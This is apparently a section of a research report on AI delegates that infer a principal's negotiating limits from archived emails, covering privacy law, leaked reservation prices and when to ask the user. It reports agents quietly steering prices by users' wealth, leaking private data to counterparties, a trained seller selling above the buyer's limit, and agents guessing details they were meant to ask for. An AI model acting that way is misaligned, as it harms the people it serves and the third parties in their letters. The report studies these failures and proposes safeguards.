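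Every user's emails had the same subject lines, and many of the emails revealed wealth only indirectly. The email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed $847,000 in capital gains for one user and $31,400 in wages for another. Most models' recommendations differed significantly between wealthy and struggling users when agents could read the messages, but no model's did when agents could see only the subject lines.

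Mara's archive holds far more than ten emails, and the method for ruling out other explanations includes having the software search for signs of a cash shortage. The analysis would therefore reveal how badly she needs the work as well as what she refuses.

### Dearer options for wealthier users

Priyanshu and colleagues measured the gap between the average prices recommended to the 16 wealthy users and the 16 struggling ones. The table shows this gap for six of the models when they had access to the profile and when the researchers blocked one entry in it.

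| Model | Flights, full profile | Flights, finances blocked | Insurance per month, full profile | Insurance, finances blocked | Insurance, employment blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | −$5 | $195 | −$1 | $236 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
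| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $56 | −$7 | $77 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where their results were reliable. Most of the gap came from higher-priced recommendations to wealthy users. Compared with agents that had no information about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights costing $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for financially struggling users. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less.

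Blocking the financial entry nearly closed the gap. Blocking other entries usually left it in place, and blocking the employment entry widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. The researchers suspect the models then relied more on the remaining signs of wealth.

An agent can also learn about someone's finances without acting on what it learns. GPT-5-nano looked up the financial entry in 87% of trials, but its flight gap was only $13.

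A wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat, so a price gap doesn't prove that the agent served anyone badly. The evidence is clearer when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to struggling ones. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. Stating a maximum price reduced the gap more than asking for the cheapest option did, and brought it close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

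Limiting how many emails an agent can read can make the problem worse. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. When limited to two emails, it opened both financial ones in 97% of trials.

These experiments tested purchases, not negotiated limits. Each trial was a single request with no counterparty, and the users were clearly wealthy or clearly struggling. Nobody appears to have tested whether a delegate that knows its principal's savings concedes more in a negotiation, but the possibility is worrying. If Mara's delegate sees a healthy bank balance, it might agree to payment after 90 days because she can afford to wait. If it sees overdue bills, it might accept a low fee to close the deal quickly.

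Mara might want either of these, but that is for her to decide. The results for price caps suggest she should give the delegate her limits as numbers where she can. "No fee below $5,000" leaves less room to guess what she can afford than "get me a good fee" does.

### What other people in the letters lose

Priyanshu and colleagues say that an agent breaches *contextual integrity* when it uses a pension email to choose a flight. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out this theory of privacy in a 2004 law review article. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people originally shared the information. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

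Suppose the furniture company's marketing manager had told Mara in a confidential email that the company wanted 90 days to pay because it was short of cash. Mara can use that to decide whether to accept. Software that reads the email only to record her decision probably stays close to what the manager expected. But if her delegate mentions the company's cash problems while negotiating with a rival furniture brand, it clearly breaks the norms under which the manager told her.

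Mara can consent to software reading what she wrote, but she can't consent for the manager. Leaving out the manager's half of the correspondence would protect the manager, but the software can't list Mara's options without it.

Some of Mara's old contracts may also contain a *confidentiality clause* that forbids her to show their terms to anyone else. Uploading such a contract to an AI company's servers could break the clause, though some clauses make exceptions for advisers or service providers. Even if the upload is allowed, the delegate could break the clause later by telling a new client what an old one paid.

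Mara's correspondence with her lawyer needs even more care. *Legal privilege* generally lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court proceedings, but in many legal systems sharing the advice with outsiders can end this protection. It may be unclear whether an AI provider counts as an outsider. A lawyer's letter about exclusivity might be the best evidence of Mara's limit in the archive, but losing privilege over it could harm her far more in a later dispute than one bad contract would. It seems sensible to keep such letters out of the search unless her lawyer agrees.

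### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's main law on personal data is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. According to its introductory notes, it protects information about any identifiable person but not information about companies as such. It therefore covers the marketing manager's emails but not the furniture company's name. Replacing the manager's name with "Client 7" doesn't change this if someone could still work out who that is.

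People who process data for purely personal or household purposes are exempt, and the notes give correspondence as an example. Someone who has software search old messages before selling a bicycle may qualify. Mara probably doesn't, because the exemption excludes anything connected with a professional or commercial activity. Companies that provide the means of processing are still covered even when their customers are exempt, so the firm that runs the delegate can't rely on a customer's exemption.

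Under Article 5, organisations and professionals must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this *purpose limitation*. The marketing manager wrote to Mara to agree on one design job. It is arguable whether using those emails to teach an AI agent how Mara negotiates is compatible with that purpose. The case for compatibility seems stronger if the software keeps only Mara's decisions than if it also builds a profile of the manager.

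EU law gives some inferences extra protection. A Lithuanian law required people who run publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing data from which people could deduce this counts as processing sensitive data, even if the data isn't sensitive in itself (case C-184/20). The GDPR prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

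The case concerned publication to the whole internet, while a delegate might show its findings only to its principal. But the court gave a general reason for reading the law broadly, that a narrow reading would undermine the protection the law is meant to provide. The broad reading could easily cover a list of negotiating limits. "No work for political parties" may reveal little about a designer, but "no work for parties that oppose abortion" suggests a political or religious belief, and "no calls on Saturdays" might suggest a religion. The letters can reveal similar things about clients, who never asked anyone to infer their limits.

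The court also pointed out that combining information makes it more intrusive, because the combination gives a detailed picture of a person's private life. Ten years of archived letters make such combinations easy.

### What a counterparty gains from a leaked limit

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's delegate needs the $1,000 limit to know when to walk away, but a seller who learns it can hold out for a price close to it.

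In Liu's worst case, a negotiator who disclosed its reservation price lost its entire share of the surplus. Results are more mixed in tests with AI models on both sides. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices at the same time and exchanged messages. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price. The table shows the range of average shares across five models.

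| Who knew the other side's limit | Buyer's share of the surplus | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50–56% | 43–50% |
| Only the seller | 58–70% | 28–42% |
| Only the buyer | 32–37% | 62–68% |
| Neither | 40–53% | 46–60% |

Bargaining theory predicts that the side with more information will capture most of the surplus. In these tests, the better-informed side got less than half. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side moving towards it.

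A delegate shouldn't rely on its opponent making this mistake, because training can correct it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to earn as much as possible as a buyer. When the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's, training raised the buyer's share of the surplus by 34 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the gain was only 10 to 14 points. Some of the larger gain may come from correcting the untrained model's poor use of the information. If Mara would work for $5,000 and a client would pay $7,000, a shift as large as the first gain would cost her about $700.

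One of the sellers the researchers trained did even more damage. On average, it sold above the buyer's maximum price, so the buyer lost money by trading. A simple check outside the language model that blocks any deal beyond the principal's limit would prevent this.

The effect of a leak also depends on who makes the offers. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the shortest talks, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When the seller made the offer, knowing the buyer's exact limit raised the seller's average gain for all ten models, compared with talks in which both sides knew only whether a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the limit did not raise the seller's gain for nine of the ten, and sometimes lowered it.

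Longer talks reduced the advantage of going first for several models, but not for all. When both sides knew both limits and could exchange six messages, sellers running on Grok 4.7 took 98.7% of the surplus if they started and 17.4% if the buyer did. The agent that started also had the last chance to make an offer, which may explain part of its advantage. If Mara's lowest fee may have leaked, her delegate should try to avoid being left only to accept or reject the last offer.

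Knowing what the other side cares about doesn't always help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) simulated car sales with ten negotiable terms. They scored each deal from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome. Giving only the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities lowered the seller's average score by 0.044 and raised the buyer's by 0.069. The models usually understood the other side's priorities, but often conceded them without getting enough in return. The experiments used models that are now fairly old, so the results offer little reassurance to a principal whose list leaks today.

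A limit such as "no exclusivity" is probably less damaging to reveal than the lowest fee a person will accept. A client who learns about it may stop asking for exclusivity, which saves everybody time. But a less honest client could demand exclusivity, pretend to give it up reluctantly, and ask for a lower fee in return.

The notes behind the list could do more harm than the list itself if they leaked. They may show that Mara was desperate for work in March, or that no client has ever tested whether she would give up copyright. A client who sees that might guess that her delegate would sell her copyright cheaply.

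### How delegates give limits away

Agents disclose stored personal information quite often in tests. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 agents respected contextual integrity across 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. Leakage rates in a single run ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%, and agents that were good at completing tasks did not always have low rates.

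When the researchers repeated each task five times, leak rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. If an agent that leaks in 32.5% of runs did so at random, five attempts would expose a leak in about 86% of tasks. The much smaller increase suggests that agents tend to leak in the same tasks each time. Rehearsing typical negotiations with a false limit could therefore catch many leaks before the agent learns any real limits.

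A delegate may be less careful when the counterparty is also an AI agent. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that language models leak more personal data to agents than to humans. Checking one message at a time may miss some leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, argues that privacy for agents that work with data depends on more than a single output. Such agents can read a user's mail and calendar and carry memory between sessions, so a delegate could reveal a limit gradually over several messages that each look harmless.

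Some benchmarks, including *TERMS-Bench*, instruct the negotiating model never to reveal its reservation price in a message. A model that always obeys can still reveal what it knows through its choices. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who can send an agent ordinary requests but can't see its memory. If an agent keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has mentioned diet, an outsider can infer that its user is probably vegetarian. Across the paper's benchmarks, a systematic version of this reasoning scored more than six times as high as the strongest earlier attack. Filtering the agent's replies still left much of the user's information exposed, while stricter controls also made the agent less useful.

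A delegate can't avoid this problem completely, because it can enforce a limit only by refusing offers, and refusals reveal the limit. Human negotiators have the same problem, but a counterparty's AI agent could test Mara's limits with fifty slightly different offers in minutes. Her delegate could respond by declining to answer repeated variations on the same proposal.

### Safeguards and what they cost in accuracy

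There seems to be no published measurement of how much each safeguard would reduce the accuracy of software that infers negotiating limits. The losses in this table are inferred from what the method needs.

| Safeguard | Main privacy benefit | Main cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search only for named limits | The software keeps fewer unrelated facts | It misses limits and restrictions that nobody listed |
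| Process the letters on the principal's own computer | The AI provider doesn't receive them | A weaker local model may misread more of them |
| Keep the limit and delete the evidence | Old letters can't leak from the delegate's memory | Nobody can check or update the limit properly |
| Exclude whole folders | The software never sees their contents | It may mistake an outside restriction for a personal limit |
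| Ask instead of mining | Other people's letters stay unread | The principal may forget a limit or describe it badly |

A search for named limits still has to read the letters to find the relevant passages. A keyword search could find them before any language model gets access, but it would miss a client who writes "we'd want you all to ourselves this year". The search list should also include outside restrictions, such as loan terms, or the software will treat every refusal as Mara's own choice.

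Local processing keeps the letters away from the provider, but it doesn't stop the delegate from misusing them. Priyanshu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on their own hardware, and its flight gap was still $138. A local model's loss of accuracy may be modest if it only misreads a few more contracts. Raising Mara's lapse rate from 5% to 10% would lower the probability that her five refusals reflect a limit on exclusivity from 89% to 87%. A local model that overlooks her loan clause would do much more harm.

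Some research supports deleting the evidence. Li and colleagues cite a test in which replacing stored conversations with summaries of key facts cut word-for-word extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%, while the system kept nearly all its ability to recall what it needed for personalisation. But a limit is harder to keep accurate than a simple fact. Suppose the software stores only "no exclusivity, 89%" and Mara later mentions that her loan contract banned exclusive work. The right figure then depends on how many of her refusals came during the loan, which nobody can work out without the dates.

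One compromise is to delete the emails but keep the rows of the evidence table, which record the date, the packages on offer and Mara's choice. The rows contain much less about other people, although a row about a $7,500 furniture contract might still identify the client. Someone should check each row for mistakes before the original email is deleted, because nobody can compare the two afterward.

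Excluding folders is the most reliable way to protect legal advice and medical letters. It may work less well for finances, because Mara might mention the same debt to her bookkeeper, her landlord and a friend. In the flight experiments, all the direct financial information was in one entry, which made it easy to block. Excluding the folder with the loan contract could also lead the software to mistake the lender's ban for Mara's own limit. She could prevent that by supplying one sentence, such as "my loan barred exclusive work until June".

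It might be better to divide the work between two programs. One would read the archive and list Mara's limits, and the other would negotiate without access to the letters. The negotiating program would receive only the limits relevant to the current deal, so it would have less to leak. Priyanshu and colleagues found no significant gap when agents saw only subject lines, which suggests that this separation could also prevent the delegate from acting on Mara's wealth. But the negotiating program would be less likely to detect that an unusual clause resembles one she struck out years ago, and even a short list can give some indication of her finances if it includes her lowest fee.

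Asking Mara directly exposes the least information, and the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* supports trying it first. The Court of Justice explains that personal data must be limited to what is necessary for its purpose. If one question to Mara would settle whether she accepts exclusivity, searching years of her clients' emails for the answer is hard to justify.

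## Deciding when to act on an inferred limit and checking the results

Suppose a client offers Mara's delegate an exclusive contract, and the software estimates a 13% chance that she would refuse any such contract. The delegate can accept, decline or ask her first. The best choice depends on more than this probability, because signing a contract Mara would never have signed may harm her far more than missing a good one.

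### Comparing three losses

Let p be the probability that the limit is real, as estimated from the prior and the tests in the archive. The delegate compares three expected losses and takes the smallest:

Loss from crossing the limit = p × the harm if the limit is real

Loss from honouring it = (1 − p) × the gain forgone if it isn't

Loss from asking = the principal's time, plus the cost of any delay

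Suppose the client offers the usual $1,500 premium, and signing would do Mara $20,000 of harm if she really has the limit. Based on one earlier refusal, the probability that she has it is 13%. The expected loss is then $2,600 from crossing the limit and $1,305 from honouring it. If asking Mara would take a few minutes of her time, worth about $50, the delegate should ask.

After five refusals, p is 90%. Suppose Mara is now travelling, so a question would cost $200. Crossing the limit has an expected loss of $18,000 and honouring it only $150, so the delegate should decline without asking. The table adds some other probabilities:

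| Probability of the limit | Loss from crossing | Loss from honouring | Best choice if asking costs $50 | Best choice if asking costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 | $1,493 | Ask | Cross |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,425 | Ask | Ask |
| 13% | $2,600 | $1,305 | Ask | Ask |
| 90% | $18,000 | $150 | Ask | Honour |
| 98% | $19,600 | $30 | Honour | Honour |

The second row could describe a limit that no client has ever tested, where 5% is only the prior. Under the rule, the delegate crosses that limit if it can't reach Mara. It honours the limit only once p exceeds the forgone gain divided by the sum of that gain and the harm, which here is about 7%.

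In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, an email assistant. LookOut estimated the probability that a user reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

A simpler policy would be to ask whenever the software is less than, say, 90% sure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that a fixed threshold ignores how much is at stake. Their agents ask only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of asking. They compared this rule with several alternatives on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The flight task resembles a delegate's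 position, since the agent saw five of a user's past choices and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer.

The calculation for Mara assumes her answer is correct. If she gave the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because she skimmed the message, the expected loss from asking at p = 13% would rise from $50 to about $440, still much less than $1,305.

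Asking is also less useful when the principal can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system called REVOIR that asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. In simulated cooking tasks without such corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. A delegate could similarly show Mara a draft contract instead of asking about each clause, but it can't rely on corrections after signing.

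How much a question disrupts someone depends partly on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. A delegate can often settle the fee and the deadline first, tell the client that exclusivity needs Mara's approval, and send her one message in the evening.

Whether to ask also depends on the particular offer. Once we allowed for the possibility that Mara would accept a high enough price, her five refusals at $7,500 left a 27% chance that she has an absolute limit and only a 2% chance that she had no objection. If another client offers $7,500, declining has an expected loss of about $35, so the delegate needn't ask. If a client offers $12,100, she might want the money, since there is a 73% chance that she has no absolute limit. Declining that offer has an expected loss of more than $1,000,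 so the delegate should ask even if asking costs $200.

### When nobody can price the harm

Mara may have no idea how much losing the copyright in her best-known drawings would cost her. Entering an enormous number would cause the same problem as an infinite penalty, because even a tiny risk would then outweigh everything else.

If she can give a range for the harm, the delegate can use *minimax regret*, which means working out how much worse each action could be than the best alternative and choosing the one with the smallest maximum. Suppose p is 13%, the harm is between $5,000 and $100,000, and the delegate can't reach her. The expected loss is $650 to $13,000 from crossing the limit and $1,305 from honouring it. Honouring is therefore at most $655 worse than crossing, but crossing could be $11,695 worse than honouring, so the delegate should honour the limit.

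The same principle can guide which questions to ask. In a simulation reported in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the software asked no questions about most of the unknown rewards and up to eight about each of a few that strongly affected the outcome.

If Mara can't give even a range, the delegate needs her permission. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) describe a robot that must reach a switch but might have to dirty a carpet or move boxes on the way. It classes everything it could change as free, locked or unknown, and leaves the unknown things alone until the user says they are free. It asks as few questions as it can, and if no permitted route exists, it stops and tells the user. In an earlier paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, the same researchers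 argue that a trustworthy agent should change only what its user has explicitly permitted.

The order of the questions also affects how many are needed. Suppose a client will accept either of two packages. Both transfer Mara's copyright, but one also requires exclusivity and the other requires her to wait 90 days for payment. There is a 50% chance that she would permit the copyright transfer and a 60% chance for each of the other terms. Asking first about the terms she is most likely to permit takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with copyright takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both packages. These figures come from an example that Zhang and colleagues worked out for their robot.

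A delegate that applied this rule to everything would have to ask about every unfamiliar clause. It seems better for the principal to name a few subjects that always need permission, such as copyright, and for the delegate to compare expected losses for the rest.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

These rules help only if the agent notices that it has something to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps held 3,051 events from a fictional user's history. Each request left out some details. The agent could infer some of them from the history but had to ask a simulated user for the others. For example, when the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, past bookings identify the restaurant but not the time or the number of guests.

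| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details the agent asked for | Requests for information that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
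| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The agents could operate the phone well enough. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but fully completed only 47.7% of the tasks, mainly because it got details wrong. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the user could provide.

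Ning and colleagues examined the tasks that two agents failed. Sometimes the agent never treated a missing detail as undecided. For instance, when the user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent booked the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases the agent recognised the gap and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often mentioned the option of asking in its written reasoning, but then guessed.

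More history did not fix this. Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full history did not raise it further. But the model asked about only 21.2% of the ask-only details when it had the full history, down from 33.6% with none. More thinking may not help either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A delegate with ten years of Mara's letters could therefore be more likely to guess about things the letters don't cover.

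A compulsory step worked better. Ning and colleagues had two agents look for open details and ask about them before starting each task:

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Ask-only details the agent asked for | Requests that were necessary | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% → 53.8% | 25.7% → 85.0% | 60.4% → 42.5% | 0.24 → 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% → 35.4% | 21.2% → 69.0% | 70.6% → 60.9% | 0.21 → 0.84 |

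Both agents completed more tasks but also asked more unnecessary questions. None of the tasks was a negotiation, and simulated users don't get tired of answering. A sensible version for a delegate would be a separate program that checks every draft contract against the list of candidate limits before the delegate signs, so that detecting a crossed limit wouldn't depend on the language model. For each limit the draft crosses, the program would calculate the three losses and use them to screen out questions that aren't worth Mara's time.

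### Putting an inferred limit to the principal

If the delegate asks Mara, "You never do exclusive work, so shall I turn this down?", the easiest answer is yes. It may then record a permanent limit when she only meant that she was busy. A better message describes the offer, gives the evidence and lists several explanations:

> A client would pay $12,100 instead of your usual $6,000 if you agreed not to design for its competitors this year. Clients have offered you $7,500 for similar terms five times, and you chose your usual terms each time. Which is closest to your view?
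>
> - I'd accept this offer.
> - I'd want a higher fee.
> - I wouldn't sign an exclusive contract at any fee.
> - Something outside my control stopped me before, such as a loan or another contract.
> - Something else.

This message leaves out the software's estimate, because "we're 90% sure you refuse exclusivity" could sound like a recommendation. The five past refusals may also influence her, since people like to seem consistent. When a lot is at stake, the delegate could ask for her decision on the new offer before showing her the record.

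Ning and colleagues also scored how well agents worded their questions. They checked whether each question was specific, whether the user could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Nearly all the agents' questions met these standards. But a leading question could meet all three, so anyone testing a delegate should check for leading questions separately.

If Mara turns down the $12,100, the delegate should record her refusal as a new test, because she was deciding on a real offer. If she says she wouldn't sign at any fee, the delegate should record that as a statement, which she might later abandon, as some of Baron and Leshner's participants did. A short follow-up can establish which clients the limit covers and when the delegate should check it again.

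If she doesn't reply, the delegate shouldn't treat her silence as permission. When a user ignored LookOut's question, it displayed an apology and disappeared, which did little harm because the user could still open the calendar. The delegate can leave exclusivity out of the deal or tell the client that it has no authority to agree to that term.

### When no deal meets every limit

Sometimes every package the client will accept crosses at least one candidate limit. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) studies a similar problem in car shopping. Its benchmark contains more than 120 requests, each from an invented customer whose preferences no car in the catalogue fully meets. The agent has to work out from the conversation which preference matters least to the customer, then drop it.

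Kurmaz tested three ways to do this. The first scores each preference's importance from the customer's answer about it. The second weighs all the preferences together at the end of the conversation. The third compares them in pairs. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, in the hardest setting, where each customer had four preferences and dropping only one of them would produce a match.

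| Method | Recommended a car | Dropped the right preference | Recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 65.9% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Weigh all preferences together | 95.1% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Compare preferences in pairs | 87.8% | 48.8% | 17.1% |
| Drop whichever leaves the fewest matching cars | 100% | 43.9% | 19.5% |
| Make the smallest change, using a constraint checker | 100% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

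The constraint checker always found a car but rarely the right one, because the easiest preference to change was often one that the customer cared about. Training the model on similar examples helped, but on a separate test set that mixed all the settings, the trained versions dropped the right preference at most 56% of the time and recommended the right car at most 48% of the time. Larger models might do better, but these results don't support letting a delegate choose for itself which limit to give up.

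Kurmaz's customers also had preferences instead of strict limits. Mara's delegate should start by giving up things she merely likes, such as a convenient deadline. If she has stated a limit herself, only she should relax it.

A delegate could easily make the mistake of dropping the least probable inferred limit, even when crossing it would do the most harm. Suppose a client insists that Mara accept either payment after 90 days or the client owning the copyright. The software estimates an 8% chance that Mara has a limit on late payment, where crossing it would do $1,000 of harm, and a 5% chance that Mara has one on copyright, where the harm would be $60,000. The expected losses are $80 and $3,000, so giving up the copyright is a much bigger risk.

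The delegate should tell Mara that no package meets every candidate limit, list which limits each package would cross, and include walking away as an option. Agents don't reliably do this. In one iPrefBench task, the user wanted a ribeye steak that had sold out and would have accepted a New York strip from another shop. One agent kept looking for the ribeye through ten different searches. A delegate could similarly try a client's patience by repeatedly proposing variations on a deal the client has already refused.

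### Testing on later deals and planted limits

The simplest check is to hide the principal's most recent deals and any letters about them, infer limits from the earlier deals, and see how well those limits predict what the principal did next. After Mara's first five deals, software that assigns a 90% probability to a limit on exclusivity would give plain terms an 85% probability in an identical sixth deal, compared with 32% without the limit. Only hidden deals that test a candidate limit are useful for this check.

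Predictions can't directly show whether a limit is real, because nobody has a complete list of a real person's limits. Liu, Luo and colleagues faced the same difficulty with human drivers in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They therefore added known constraints to simulated robot and highway tasks, trained simulated experts to obey them, and tested whether four methods could learn the constraints from the experts' behaviour.

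Their benchmark uses two main measures. The *constraint violation rate* is the probability that an agent trained with the inferred constraints breaks a true one during a run. *Feasible cumulative rewards* are the total rewards the agent collects before breaking any constraint. Results from a simulated walking robot show why both are necessary. The robot never broke the constraint under one method but earned an average reward of only 28, while under another it broke the constraint in 19% of runs and earned 127. For a delegate, the equivalent measures would be how often it signs a deal that crosses a true limit and how much its acceptable deals are worth.

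Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on experts who sometimes broke the rules. Violations increased with the share of demonstrations that contained one, and even the most robust method did much worse when that share was 80%.

Researchers could assign limits to simulated principals in the same way, generate deals and letters for them, and run the software without showing it the limits. Some principals should have no limits, and others should have high prices, loan clauses, a habit of bluffing, or limits that no client ever tests. If the simulation uses the same choice rule as the software, the results will look too good, so some principals should choose in other ways. In a trial with real people, participants could write down their limits in a sealed list beforehand, although they would probably forget a few.

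Evaluators should count false limits and missed limits separately. Suppose 100 simulated principals have ten candidate limits each, and 5% of the candidates are real. That makes 50 real limits and 950 that nobody holds. A program that never infers a limit would be right about 95% of the candidates but miss all 50 real limits. A program that finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly infers 38 others would also be right about 95%. If a client tried to cross every candidate limit once, and the delegates never asked, the earlier figures for harm and forgone gain would give total losses of $1 million for the first program and $257,000 for the second.

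The report should also show how many times clients tested each limit in the records. If the software misses a limit after five tempting offers, something is probably wrong with the method or the rewards. If no client ever tested the limit, only a better prior or a question could have helped. An overall error rate would not separate these two cases.

### Good predictions from the wrong limit

Software that predicts behaviour well may still have inferred the wrong limit. Liu and colleagues showed this on a 7-by-7 grid, where they could compare the inferred constraints with the true ones. With most methods, the trained agent behaved much like the expert, but the inferred constraints differed significantly from the true ones and usually covered too many squares. An agent can follow the expert's route perfectly even when its inferred constraints wrongly forbid much of the rest of the grid.

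The same could easily happen with Mara. Whether the explanation is an absolute limit, a loan clause or a high price, she would usually choose plain terms when the offer is $7,500, so predicting such deals well does little to show which explanation is right. The hidden deals should therefore include some where the explanations lead to different predictions, such as an unusually high offer or one made after she repaid the loan.

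A simple way to check for false limits is to send Mara a small random sample of the offers the delegate turned down each month and ask which she would have accepted.

### Mara's record

The record for each candidate limit should show the evidence behind the probability and what the delegate will do about it. This is the entry for exclusivity after the five refusals at $7,500, assuming that the software found no loan clause or other outside restriction:

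| Candidate limit | Probability | Tests | Highest offer refused | Explanations still open | Mara's answer | Delegate's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity | 27%, or 90% if a high price is ruled out | 5, all refused | $7,500, against $6,000 on plain terms | Absolute limit; high price; a restriction missing from the archive | Not yet asked | Decline offers up to $7,500; ask Mara about anything higher |
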